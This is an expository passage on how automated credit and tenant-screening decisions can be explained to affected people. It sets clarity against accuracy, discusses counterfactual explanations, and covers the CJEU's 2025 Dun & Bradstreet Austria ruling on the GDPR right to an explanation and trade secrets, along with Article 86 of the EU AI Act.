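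Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that clarity and accuracy can conflict. A detailed account may describe the process correctly but be useless to most recipients, while a short one may be easy to follow but leave out a lot. They compare this to how a neuroscientist describes a new finding in full to a colleague, in less detail to a student, and differently again to friends and parents. They therefore let the standard of accuracy vary with the audience.

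That flexibility is reasonable for omissions, but it could also excuse false statements. An example of the difference between omission and error is the old credit-scoring system that gave newcomers more points than people who had stayed three years.

| Explanation of the points for length of residence | Easy to understand? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| "The longer you have lived at your address, the better" | Yes | No |
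| The full table of points for every length of stay | With some effort | Yes |
| "You would have got more points for a stay of three months, or of eight years" (to someone who has stayed two) | Yes | Yes |

The last version omits most of the rule but is still accurate, because it answers a question about one applicant instead of describing the whole system. The landlord could likewise tell A, "You would have passed without the eviction filing." This is correct and as simple as "Applicants with an eviction filing fail," which is wrong because applicant B passed with one.

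A short, accurate answer of this kind may not exist for a complex model. If A's result depended on hundreds of small effects that modified one another, any explanation short enough for A to understand might leave out most of what mattered. Anyone checking whether a short explanation is a fair summary would then need the longer account, even if A never reads it.

The principle on knowledge limits could help with the problem in the experiments on flats. A model that detected that a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms was unlike its training data could withhold its prediction or attach a warning. In the fourth experiment the researchers supplied that warning themselves, and it improved people's estimates more than seeing the weights did.

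### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has had to decide how much of this a company must provide to the person affected. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had rated her as not creditworthy.

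The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had. D&B had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month.

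An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that D&B had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, then decided that D&B had done enough, although D&B had told CK nothing new. CK challenged this before Vienna's administrative court, whose expert drew up a list of what D&B should provide:

- the personal data that D&B had used to calculate each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
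- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value D&B had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert added a list of scores that D&B had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check all this. The administrative court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

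Although the phone company had turned CK down, D&B had to explain itself because of a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that since that judgment a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

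#### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. A company can't satisfy this right by sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even if the system is complicated, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used and how it arrived at the result.

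According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person both to understand the decision and to challenge it. The court tied the right to an explanation to the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision, which people can't exercise properly without knowing the reasons for the decision.

The court suggested that, for scoring like D&B's, it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In A's case the landlord could write, "We used your rental history, your income and an eviction filing, and without the filing we would have accepted you." That is easier to understand than the formula and gives A more to act on. Regulation B in the US, by contrast, lets a lender name the factor without saying how a change in it would have affected the result.

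The court did not say which change a company should describe, so a landlord could still mention only A's income and leave out the filing.

A counterfactual also doesn't show that the filing belongs to a stranger. The court pointed out that people check whether their data are correct through their right of access to the data, rather than through the right to an explanation. When a company did not collect the data from the person, the GDPR also entitles that person to any available information about the source, so A could learn that the entry came from a screening company. Under EU law, a person may therefore need both the explanation and the record.

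Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a related right, which would let people obtain clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and involve high-risk systems listed in the Act. The GDPR's right covers decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes using a system's output. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The Act's list includes systems that assess creditworthiness but does not mention tenant screening as such, so it is uncertain whether a landlord's software would count.

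#### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

The CJEU rejected D&B's argument about trade secrets as a general rule. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide this in advance, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

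Under the ruling, a person such as CK can receive a good explanation without receiving the formula. But the company may still have to let an independent body examine the information it wants to protect.

The authority or court that receives the information may also be the only body able to tell whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that a company could tell people anything if they had no way to check it. The expert's list of other people's scores was meant to prevent this by giving people something to compare their own scores with. The CJEU did not adopt the list as a general requirement, and information of this kind would normally go to the authority or court first.

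CK herself had reason to doubt the explanation only because a very good credit rating does not fit with a refusal. If she had been given a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would have had no reason to doubt it.
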